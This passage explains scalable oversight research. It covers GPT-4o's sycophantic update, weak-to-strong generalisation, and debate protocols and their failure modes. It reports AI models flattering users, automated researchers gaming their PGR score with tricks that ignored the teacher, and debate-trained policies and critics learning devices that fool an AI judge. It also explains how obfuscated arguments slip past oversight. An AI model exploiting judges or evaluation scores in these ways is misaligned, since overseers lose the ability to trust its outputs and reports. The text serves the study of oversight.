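Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from users, rather than hired annotators, has already led to misleading behaviour in real products. The best-documented case involves GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to it on 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

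*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's best explanation of how this happened. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the shift larger. OpenAI does not report an experiment that separates the causes.

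Before the release, OpenAI also ran an A/B test that gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The results were good. User approval had therefore helped both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked. The test could show that people liked the update, but people who reward flattery during training are likely to reward it in a test too.

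OpenAI's standard tests also generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. The warning came from staff who talk to each new model before launch, in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of these expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and released the update because the users who tried it had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call".

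OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison called it a big story in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and wrote that several journalists had already contacted him about it.

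The testers' impressions were the closest thing OpenAI had to a means of detecting the problem, because they did not come from users' ratings. But nobody could quantify them, and OpenAI had no rule for stopping a release because of them. It has since promised to block launches over such concerns even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

The failure lasted only a few days in public, probably because flattery is easy to recognise once somebody points it out and many people could compare their conversations. An invented traffic figure in a council report would be much harder to notice. Even with flattery, the discovery came after the release, and every measurement OpenAI had consulted beforehand had been favourable.

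### Students that do better than their teachers

A flawed teacher doesn't always produce a student with the same flaws. Burns and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), studied what happens when a small model supervises a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual procedure in three steps:

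1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the teacher, and its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Have the teacher label new examples, mistakes included, and train a larger model on those labels. This is the student, and its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The *performance gap recovered* compares the three results:

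$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so its PGR is 0.6. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had trained on the answer key scores 1.

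A student can beat its teacher because a large model may already have the skill it needs from *pretraining*, its initial training on huge amounts of text. The labels then only have to indicate which skill to use, which they can do even when some are wrong. Burns and colleagues got better results on most of their language tasks by adding a training term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, so that it can more easily disagree with a mistaken label. In the vault example, a student that copied every error would be the human simulator, and a student with a high PGR behaves more like the direct translator.

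*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, found that the student depends heavily on the quality of the teacher and starts to fit the teacher's errors if training goes on too long. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that on an image-recognition test the performance gap recovered (PGR) fell steadily as the gap between teacher and student widened, which is discouraging for supervising systems far more capable than people.

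The student also has fewer chances to exploit its teacher than a policy has to exploit a judge. In the basic procedure, the teacher labels a fixed set of examples before the student trains, so the student gains nothing by producing new examples that the teacher would mislabel. The evidence on weak-to-strong generalisation is therefore encouraging about the risk that a student copies its teacher's mistakes, but it gives little information about the risk that a policy finds and exploits a judge's mistakes.

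### Automated researchers on the same problem

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported much better results in *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on raising the PGR, running their own experiments and sharing findings on a forum. The teacher was an open model with about 0.5 billion parameters, the student was an open model with 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

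The best method also worked on tasks it had not been designed for, with a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human result. The second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on coding, where it did worse than the teacher's labels alone would suggest.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, is a technical account of the same study. Wen also led the 2024 human study. One method in the paper estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example, combines the teacher's label with the larger model's own leaning, and trains the student on the result. It then repeats the process using the student's improved predictions. This method reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task.

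Anthropic tried that method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems with which it trains its products. The technical account reports a gain of 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The method needs the larger model to have a clear preference between two answers before training, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, since they tried only one simple way of asking it. The result doesn't rule out success with another approach, but the PGR of 0.97 comes from small models and has not yet carried over to a commercial one.

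Anthropic chose this problem because it has one objective measure of success, which most safety research lacks. The agents still found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths question was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. Another, which had to predict whether programs worked, ran them on tests and used the results. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions and get a PGR score back as often as they liked, so they could exploit the score as a reward.

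The researchers detected and disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents spaced out their submissions and used the same tricks. Anthropic recommends that people inspect the methods of automated researchers as well as their results, because a method that ignores the teacher can still earn a high score.

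## Debate: relying on an opponent to expose errors

Anthropic's advice to inspect the methods of automated researchers assumes that someone can follow those methods. In debate, a second AI system, about as capable as the first, inspects the first system's work and earns its reward by convincing a judge that the first is wrong. The judge decides who wins, but ideally has to understand only the point on which the two systems finally disagree.

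### The game, move by move

Irving and colleagues set out the game in five steps:

1. Two AI systems, the *debaters*, receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses (a *zero-sum* game), so each debater learns to do whatever makes it more likely to win.

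The debaters can be copies of one model that trains by playing against itself, as the strongest Go programs did. The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, such as "choose the debater who said the most useful true thing." Each debater can choose which side to defend.

One example in the 2018 paper is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the express passport service takes only two weeks, and Alice resigns if she has no answer. The judge could have felt certain after each of these statements, so the debate ends when a debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind, regardless of how sure the judge feels.

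Nobody in this exchange compares the beaches or makes the case for Hawaii. Alice would lose if she switched to Hawaii halfway through, because she would be conceding that Alaska was wrong. A debate follows one path through the possible arguments, and Irving and colleagues expect strong debaters to choose the path that matters most. They compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't assess the moves but can count the score at the end.

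Debate depends on a hypothesis from Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep the lie consistent with everything the opponent might point at, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Suppose the debaters can see a photograph of a cat and the judge can't. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob needs another lie to cover the first. Irving and colleagues present the hypothesis as something to test in each setting. Even if it holds for a photograph, it may not hold for a thirty-year economic forecast.

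### What the judge has to get right

A theorem behind the optimism about debate replaces the human judge with a computer program that must finish in *polynomial time*, meaning that its work grows moderately as the question gets longer. Such a program can solve some problems unaided. If an AI system gives it an answer and supporting evidence, it can also settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are quick to check, such as an enormous sudoku. If two AI systems argue in front of the program and both play perfectly, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

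Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must then say how many are below 500 and how many are above. If she gives the true figure of 95 for the lower half, she has to claim 74 for the upper half, which is one too many. Bob challenges the upper half, Alice splits it again, and after about ten halvings they reach a single number that Alice calls prime and Bob does not. The judge only has to do a few additions and test that number. For numbers of up to 100 digits, the game takes about 330 rounds, whereas no known method could count those primes directly in the lifetime of the universe.

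The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake on the last small question. Suppose the judge believes that 777 is prime, when it is 3 × 7 × 37. Alice chooses where to put her extra prime, so she puts it at 777. Bob can trace the lie to that number and still lose. The judge accepts the false total every time, despite being right about every other number below 1,000.

Irving and colleagues tested debate in a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. Debate made the judge, an image classifier, much more accurate, but the lies that still succeeded mostly involved a few digits, such as a 4 passed off as a 9. The researchers describe their complexity-theory results as analogies and leave open whether people are reliable enough to be the judge. They expect that above some threshold of reliability, only the debaters' abilities would limit the method.

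Human judges also have to follow rules that may feel unnatural. A debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, even if the opponent made several others, because otherwise debates could not stay short. If Alice makes one moving point and one weak one, and Bob shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge should rule for Bob. Irving and colleagues worry that people will go on believing the moving point.

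### Finding a flaw and getting the judge to accept it

When a model, Alice, is trained by debate to write a council report, an opponent, Bob, looks for errors such as an invented ministry study. This is better than relying on a reader who works alone, but Bob's discovery changes the rewards only if the judge accepts it. Suppose Bob points out that no such study exists, Alice replies that the ministry circulated it internally, and the judge believes her. Alice is rewarded and Bob is penalized, so training makes Alice more likely to invent studies and Bob less likely to object to them.

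Unlike the single reader's log, the debate log contains Bob's objection, and an outsider who reread the exchange with a library catalogue could see that he was right. This evidence may disappear as training goes on, though, because a debater that loses whenever it makes a certain objection will stop making it. Later debates about ministry studies might contain no objection, and anyone reading them would conclude that the debaters agreed.

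The scores also don't show whether answers are improving or getting worse, because the two rewards in a zero-sum game always average to zero. A company would have to rely on other evidence, most likely the fact that its answers survive attack by a capable opponent. This sounds more convincing than one reader's approval, probably to customers as well.

After training, the company doesn't need to hold the debates. Irving and colleagues point out that the model can state its answer, as in the second step of the game, and stop there, although it could still simulate a debate to strengthen the answer. In that case, the council gets a report that no opponent has challenged, from a model that learned its habits while facing one. Because human time is expensive, developers could also train a reward model on human verdicts and let it judge most of the debates. They could check the reward model by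 showing it and a person the same debates, but this would measure only whether the two agree.

Some questions are too hard for either debater, and the right response is to admit ignorance. Irving and colleagues therefore want judges to reward a debater who argues successfully that a question can't be settled. They note two ways this can go wrong. If the debaters plead ignorance all the time, people will notice that the system is useless. If one debater claims to know something it doesn't, and the other cannot win by saying so, people may never find out.

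### A hundred steps and one mistake

Beth Barnes pointed out in 2020 that a debater can build an *obfuscated argument*, a case for a false conclusion with so many steps that nobody in the debate can find the faulty step. This problem is separate from the judge's weaknesses and more fundamental.

Suppose Alice claims that the traffic charge will make the city richer over thirty years. Her argument has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and one is wrong. Bob has separate evidence that the conclusion is false, so he knows there is a mistake but cannot find it. Alice may not know where it is either. Bob picks a step at random and challenges it. In 99 debates out of 100 he picks a sound step, and the judge checks it carefully, finds nothing wrong and rules for Alice. In those debates, the log records that an opponent challenged the argument and that a human examined the disputed point and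 upheld it.

If Alice's argument has 100 steps, one of them faulty, and Bob can only guess which step to challenge, the argument wins 99% of debates even if the judge never makes an error. A sound argument of the same length would always win, so training rewards right answers only one percentage point more often than wrong ones. Bob would need 69 debates on the same argument for an even chance of challenging the faulty step. If Alice can split each step into 100 smaller ones, his chance of finding the mistake in one debate falls to one in 10,000.

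The theorem avoids this because it gives the honest debater unlimited computing power, so Bob could check everything. Real debaters will have roughly equal and limited power. Refusing to accept long arguments does not solve the problem, since a correct argument with 100 steps looks just like Alice's. The problem also arose without anyone intending it in the experiments that Barnes reported. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) says this suggests that some kinds of debate will tend to drift towards obfuscation.

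An earlier answer to the problem was to stop breaking arguments into pieces. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially many. It also extends the method to AI systems that behave randomly, which the 2018 protocol for checking long computations couldn't handle. However, the debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form that a person could check, and the main attraction of debate had been that nobody would need to do that. In a debate about a large change to a computer program, for example, the author would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

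### Making the first debater find the mistake

The newer protocol, *prover-estimator debate*, changes which debater has to do the searching. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first published it in June 2025. It goes as follows:

1. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question and breaks her case into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. He does nothing else.
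3. Alice picks one claim and states that Bob's probability for it is too high, or too low.
4. The debate continues on that claim, which Alice breaks up in turn, until the remaining claim is small enough for a human to judge.

Bob wins if neither of them can find a flaw. In the original game, that situation favoured Alice.

In the example with 100 steps, Bob suspects that one step is wrong, so he gives each step a 99% probability of being correct. These are the probabilities one would expect if exactly one randomly chosen step were false, so they are compatible with a false conclusion. Alice has to show that one of them is far off. Bob is off by only one percentage point on each of the 99 correct steps. He is far off only on the faulty step, which Alice can't find and which would refute her own argument if she pointed it out, so she loses even though nobody has found the mistake.

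An honest Alice with 100 sound steps would also lose, because Bob could give each step a probability of 99% and again be off by only one percentage point each time. The protocol cannot distinguish the true argument from the false one, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to have it reject both. Their guarantee that a right answer wins therefore covers only arguments with *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not greatly affect whether the main claim is true.

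To meet the condition, Alice could argue that a charge has cut traffic by citing counts from 30 junctions, any 20 of which would be enough. If Bob lowers his probability for each count by a point or two, her conclusion still stands. To defeat it, he has to give low probabilities to many accurate counts, and Alice can then pick one and show that he is badly wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example from software. Finding a bug by reading code is hard, but a reviewer can often guess where bugs are likely and ask for tests. An author with good code can supply enough tests that no single one matters much.

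"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest prover can always win if she has a stable way to argue and can answer the smaller questions correctly. It also proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation. The second result holds whether or not the argument is stable, so stability affects how useful the protocol is but not how safe it is.

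When the condition fails, the system loses debates it should win. These false rejections are the kind of error people are more likely to notice. In the original game, the same difficulty let wrong answers win. The new log won't show whether or where Alice made a mistake, but it won't record the answer as verified either.

The proof has gaps that matter for training. Its guarantee holds only on average, so wrong answers can win on a small fraction of questions, and those might be the important ones. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's. The proof constructs it by playing Alice against herself many times, which works only once her strategy is fixed. In training, both debaters keep changing, and a proof that a good Bob exists doesn't show that training will find him.

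The theorem originally contained an error. It defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, the chance that one claim is true given the others. The July 2026 version uses marginal probabilities, which treat each claim alone, and includes a note that this repairs an error in the main theorem. Three theorists who had not worked on the 2025 version, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error. Proofs are an easy case, because a reader who spots a gap can show it to everyone else, and no debate or reward was involved. Even so, the error stood in public for some time.

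### Penalising arguments that depend on every detail

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Bob can directly attack the structure of Alice's argument. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and states which are true. Bob then either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses at once, or picks one of the smaller claims to pursue.

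One example is an AI system's research paper that relies on a statistical assumption. Suppose everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if most correct published papers support it. There are 99 such papers, and Alice claims that 66 of them do. Bob, her opponent, doesn't have to read all 66. If Alice's conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and have at least a one in four chance of catching her.

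If Alice had claimed 50 supporting papers out of 99, a single false one would overturn the conclusion, and Bob would have a one in 50 chance of finding it. Under the new rules he would win by showing that the argument depends on every one of those papers. The 100-step forecast would also lose to this objection, because one bad step anywhere invalidates it.

The sensitivity of an argument, written $\rho$ and technically called its *fractional block sensitivity*, is about 4 when 66 of 99 papers support the claim. It also gives Bob his odds. If he follows the right recipe for picking claims, he has at least a one in $\rho$ chance of choosing a false one. When the debate goes through $d$ rounds of breaking claims up, the chance of ending on a false claim is at least

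$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d}}$$

With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, Bob has a one in 64 chance of catching the lie in a single debate, so he would need about 190 debates for a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Checking everything would mean checking 99 × 99 × 99 claims, or nearly a million.

The protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee is stronger in two respects. It holds for every question, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob no longer needs a strategy tailored to Alice's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable, but their theorem is about the game, and the prediction about training has yet to be tested.

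They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such problems if it treats the human judge as a *black box* that answers questions without revealing how it reaches the answers. Every theoretical paper on debate so far has treated people this way. Further progress will therefore require some assumption about how human judgements are related, for example that people who answer one question correctly will also answer certain related ones correctly.

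### When the judge is wrong about the small question

Both new protocols represent human judgement as an *oracle*, which in computer science is a hypothetical device that answers any question in a single step. The right answer to the large question is the one that follows from the oracle's answers to the small ones. The theorems therefore guarantee that debate will reach the conclusion implied by a person's small judgements. They don't guarantee a true conclusion when those judgements are wrong. If a panel of physicists in 1880 took it as obvious that every wave needs a medium, a perfectly designed debate judged by them could have confirmed the luminiferous aether.

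Irving and colleagues raised the worry in 2018. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, a habit that psychologists call *belief bias*. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't. The paper suggests some remedies:

- take a majority vote among several judges
- give more weight to people who do better on independent tests of judgement
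- word the instructions so that people think about what they know rather than what they believe
- train judges
- work out which questions people can't judge, and avoid relying on debate for those

Voting doesn't correct a false belief that all the judges share. The last remedy on the list would help most, but it also needs the most outside information, because a judge who is wrong about 777 feels as certain as one who is right.

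Irving returned to the problem in the AI Security Institute's 2025 post on dodging systematic human errors, proposing that a protocol should avoid the questions people get wrong. The example of the 99 papers suggests how a stable argument, unlike one that needs every step, makes this possible. If an honest Alice expects the judge to misunderstand three of her 66 papers, she can concede those three and rely on the other 63, which are still a comfortable majority.

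This works for scattered mistakes. But if the judge misunderstands every paper that uses a certain statistical method, and 20 of the 66 use it, Alice can no longer make an honest case. A dishonest Alice could exploit the same misunderstanding. The proposal also assumes that the debaters know the judge's errors better than the judge does. This is plausible for a very capable system, but a dishonest debater would know them too.

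### What a safety case built on debate would need

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, like those engineers write for nuclear plants and railway signals. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) drafted one for an AI system trained by debate in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. In their summary, they expect debate to solve *outer alignment*, the problem of giving a system a reward that matches what people want from it, if training is guaranteed to try out enough strategies, the problem of obfuscated arguments is solved, and the human input is good.

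The paper is a sketch, and it presents these as conditions that somebody still has to meet. The worked examples above indicate what a developer would see if each condition failed.

| Condition | How it could fail | What the developer would see | Silent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough exploration | Neither debater ever tries the objection that would expose a wrong answer | The answer wins | Yes |
| No obfuscated arguments, in the original game | Bob can't find the one bad step in 100 | The answer wins after a human check | Yes |
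| No obfuscated arguments, in the newer protocols | A right answer has no stable argument | The answer loses | Usually not |
| Good human input | The judge is wrong about the last small question | The answer wins | Yes |

Exploration failures can be especially hard to notice. If both debaters are copies of one model, they may share the same gaps, and an objection that never occurs to Bob won't occur to Alice either. The transcript would not show that anything was missing. The theory assumes that each debater plays its best strategy, so its theorems leave open whether training produces debaters that do.

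The newer protocols make one silent failure visible, which is a substantial gain, but it may not stay visible. A company that sees too many good answers lose will be tempted to let Alice rely on more sensitive arguments, perhaps by raising the limit on $\rho$ from 4 to 50. More answers would then win, some of them for bad reasons, and the failure would be silent again because nobody would question the approvals as they had the rejections.

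Good human input is the condition that better debate rules are least able to supply. Any mistake the judge makes on the final question directly affects the reward, and the two debaters spend the whole game working toward that question. To test judges beforehand, a developer would have to use the kind of small questions that trained debaters choose.

### Whether people could meet the conditions

In August 2026, Irving discussed these prospects with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI is likely to be catastrophic. They spoke for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, a conference on alignment theory. By then Irving had left the AI Security Institute to become chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation working on aligning superintelligence. The LessWrong user gustaf (2026) published the conversation as *Transcript*.

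Yudkowsky and Irving began by taking turns to state beliefs that each suspected the other would reject, and showed how strongly they disagreed by holding a hand near the floor or high in the air. Yudkowsky first said he expected superalignment, the task of making superhuman systems safe, to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed Resolution's plans for making a difference, followed by scalable oversight in depth.

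Yudkowsky's opening claim is about institutions, so a better protocol can answer only part of it. Most of the conditions in the table depend on the organisation, which has to find judges who are good at the small questions, pay them for the time the work takes, and keep the limit on sensitive arguments even when it is losing customers. OpenAI overrode a warning from its own testers about GPT-4o.

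## What happens to the judge when debate is tested and trained

The theory of debate assumes a judge who gets the small questions right and debaters who play well. Real judges make mistakes, and debaters in training learn whatever wins. Researchers test real judges by holding debates on questions with known answers and counting the judge's mistakes. In most of these experiments, the debaters are existing models instructed to argue. Only a few groups have trained debaters on the judge's verdicts, as Irving and colleagues proposed.

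### Debates without training

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on nine sets of two-option questions, covering reading, science, maths, logic and images. The debaters were copies of one strong model, and most of the judges were weaker models. The researchers compared debate with a judge that answered alone, and with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it.

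Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, but consultancy was a fairly weak baseline. The researchers had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, and in those cases the judge heard only the wrong side. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the question was about an article that only the debaters could read, and on other tasks it gave a small advantage or none.

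A further test let the AI system choose which answer to defend, which is closer to what a trained system would do. In consultancy, the judge was equally convinced by right and wrong choices, so training on those verdicts would have reinforced the system's mistakes. In debate, the judge sided with right choices slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often.

### Why judge accuracy can mislead

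Most of these studies rate a method by *judge accuracy*, the share of questions on which the judge ends up with the right answer. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) show the problem with this measure using the extreme case of a judge who believes whatever the AI system claims. On a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be more than 90% accurate. Yet the judge contributes nothing, and would also believe a system that had learned to lie.

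Their alternative, the *agent score difference* (ASD), measures how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\top} - \log p_{\bot}$$

Here $p_{\top}$ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing the system argue for it, and $p_{\bot}$ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after hearing the system argue for that. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both are 1, so the ASD is 0. A negative value would mean that the system does better by lying than by being honest.

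If approval rates stand in for probabilities, a council reader who approves 95% of right reports and 20% of wrong ones has an ASD of 1.56. If the reader instead approves 80% of wrong reports, the ASD drops to 0.17. Judge accuracy also depends on the share of reports that are right, so a mostly honest policy can give a gullible reader high accuracy.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school maths problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Debate had the highest ASD. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone, apparently because the conversation gave the consultant extra chances to mislead. The demonstration was small, and the dishonesty came from instructions to argue for the false answer. A system that had learned through training to deceive this judge might be far better at it. Calculating the ASD also requires an answer key to establish which side is true.

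Training on debates began with similar reading questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges became more accurate when debaters were trained through self-play. An earlier attempt by other researchers had found no significant gain. In both experiments, the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time. The experiments therefore tested how well a judge follows a debate between trained debaters, but not whether training makes a system's own answers more accurate.

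### Google DeepMind's training experiment

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published an experiment in which the policy, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote its own answers to competition maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose parameters stayed fixed throughout. The researchers set aside half of the problems for measurement, and the judge working alone solved about 67% of these. The policy started slightly below this level and soon passed it, much as a new model might overtake the previous model that supervises its training.

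They trained the policy in three ways:

1. *Single judge.* Alice writes a solution, and the judge votes eight times on whether her final answer is right. Her reward is the share of votes in her favour.
2. *Debate.* Bob, who is the same model with different instructions, writes a short criticism of the solution before the judge votes. If Alice's reward is $r$, Bob's is $1 - r$.
3. *Answer key.* Alice's reward is 1 if her final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. This shows roughly how far the policy could get with a perfect judge.

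In the first two, the researchers used the answer key only for measurement. They tracked the policy's accuracy, and they tracked the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = (t - f)\,\sqrt{\frac{a\,(1-a)}{R\,(1-R)}}$$

As in the equation for the average reward, $a$ is the share of answers that are right, $t$ is the share of right answers that the judge approves, $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge approves, and $R$ is the share of all answers that the judge approves. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge who guesses scores about 0, and a judge who is always wrong scores −1.

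In the worked example from the council reports, training starts with $a$ at 0.6, $t$ at 0.95, $f$ at 0.2 and $R$ at 0.65, which gives an MCC of 0.77. In the ending where the policy fooled the reader, the MCC falls to 0.23, although the average reward rises from 0.65 to 0.875. In the ending where the reports improved, the MCC is 0.68. It drops slightly even though the reader's habits have not changed, because there are few wrong reports left to reject. A small drop in the MCC can therefore be harmless, but a large drop alongside falling accuracy is a bad sign.

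Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking, and they saw it fall with the single judge. Reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts became less reliable and the policy's accuracy peaked and then declined.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on the held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while reward rises |
| Debate | 74.7% | Accuracy stays roughly level |
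| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy stays roughly level |

Debate closed 2.1 points, or 45%, of the 4.7-point gap between the single judge and the answer key. The gain is small, and it rests on three training runs with the single judge, four with debate and one with the answer key. The researchers put the probability that debate's peak was really higher at 99.9%, but they note that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to one problem as independent. They consider the stability after the peak more important than the two extra points.

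During single-judge training, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to about 500. They became superficial, repeated Alice's steps and accepted claims she had not justified. The judge's parameters never changed, so the cause must have been Alice's answers. She had learned to include passages that were aimed at the verdict and added nothing to the mathematics. The most common of these devices appeared in about 90% of her answers by the time training was 30% complete. When Bob also took part, Alice did not develop the same devices, though she still took shortcuts, and the judge kept working through the solutions step by step.

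A company could notice shrinking replies without an answer key, but they would be an unreliable warning. In a later experiment with a weaker judge, replies got shorter under every arrangement, including those in which debate was helping.

### Knowing when to stop

If the developers had stopped single-judge training when accuracy peaked, they would have lost only about two points compared with debate. Kenton and colleagues knew where the peak was because they had the answer key. Without one, a developer sees the reward keep rising smoothly past that point and can't tell which saved version of the model is best. Accuracy then falls further the longer training continues.

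Testing on questions the model hasn't trained on, the standard safeguard in machine learning, does not help here because the same judge grades the new questions. In these experiments, the gap between the reward on training problems and the reward on unseen problems was smaller with an AI judge than with the answer key. The model had learned something general, which a developer would normally welcome, but part of what it had learned was how to convince the judge.

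The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained on only a fifth of the problems. They attribute this to the judge having much the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. Tricks that work on the judge may therefore carry over to new questions more easily than mathematics does. If so, a fairly small number of questions where the judge is easy to fool could affect the policy's behaviour everywhere.

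Debate makes training past the peak less harmful, because accuracy stays roughly level afterwards, but it doesn't help a developer find the peak. This may be the most useful thing about debate for a task without an answer key, but the developer has to trust that it holds. The company writing council reports could see that reward had levelled off, but not whether accuracy had levelled off too or had begun to fall.

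Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking than having it judge one at a time. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and made the later decline worse. But when the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, debate training overcame the instruction, and she ended up about as accurate as without it. The researchers call this a mild test, since an instruction is easier to unlearn than a habit acquired in training.

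Nobody knows whether these results extend beyond maths to judgement tasks such as reports on public policy. The researchers expect an AI judge to have more trouble telling persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones when no calculation can settle the matter. For future work, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with a smaller policy and judge and treating a stronger AI judge as a stand-in for the truth, though this would miss errors that both judges share. Gao and colleagues used their gold model in much the same way.

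### When the critic learns to fool the judge

Bob also earns his reward from the judge, so he has the same incentive as Alice to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In preliminary experiments with no length limit, his criticisms grew longer and longer. The judge favoured long criticisms, Bob won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers solved the problem by penalising criticisms above a set length, trying limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. They think debate training will probably produce critics who exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them.

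The 100-word limit keeps Bob from overwhelming the judge, but it may also keep him from making a good point, because a subtle error in a proof can take longer to explain. Even with the limit, he relied on emphatic language and quibbled about the wording of problems, though he also raised genuine objections to steps Alice had skipped. Under the standard instructions, he was supposed to confirm any correct solution. He often did so early in training but rarely later, because agreeing with Alice reduced his reward.

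Kenton and colleagues are not very worried about Bob being unfair, since the developer keeps only Alice's first answer after training. They think his unfairness doesn't matter as long as Alice learns to write solutions that hold up against him. They still count his tricks among the method's main drawbacks, and hope that different rules, or different instructions for the judge, will reduce them.

The log makes it easy to spot a critic who wins almost every debate, but not one who is only somewhat too strong. Suppose Alice wins 60% of her debates. It could be that 60% of her answers are right and the judge is always correct, or that 80% are right and Bob persuades the judge to reject a quarter of those. The single reader's average score has the same ambiguity, except that in debate the hidden errors are false rejections.

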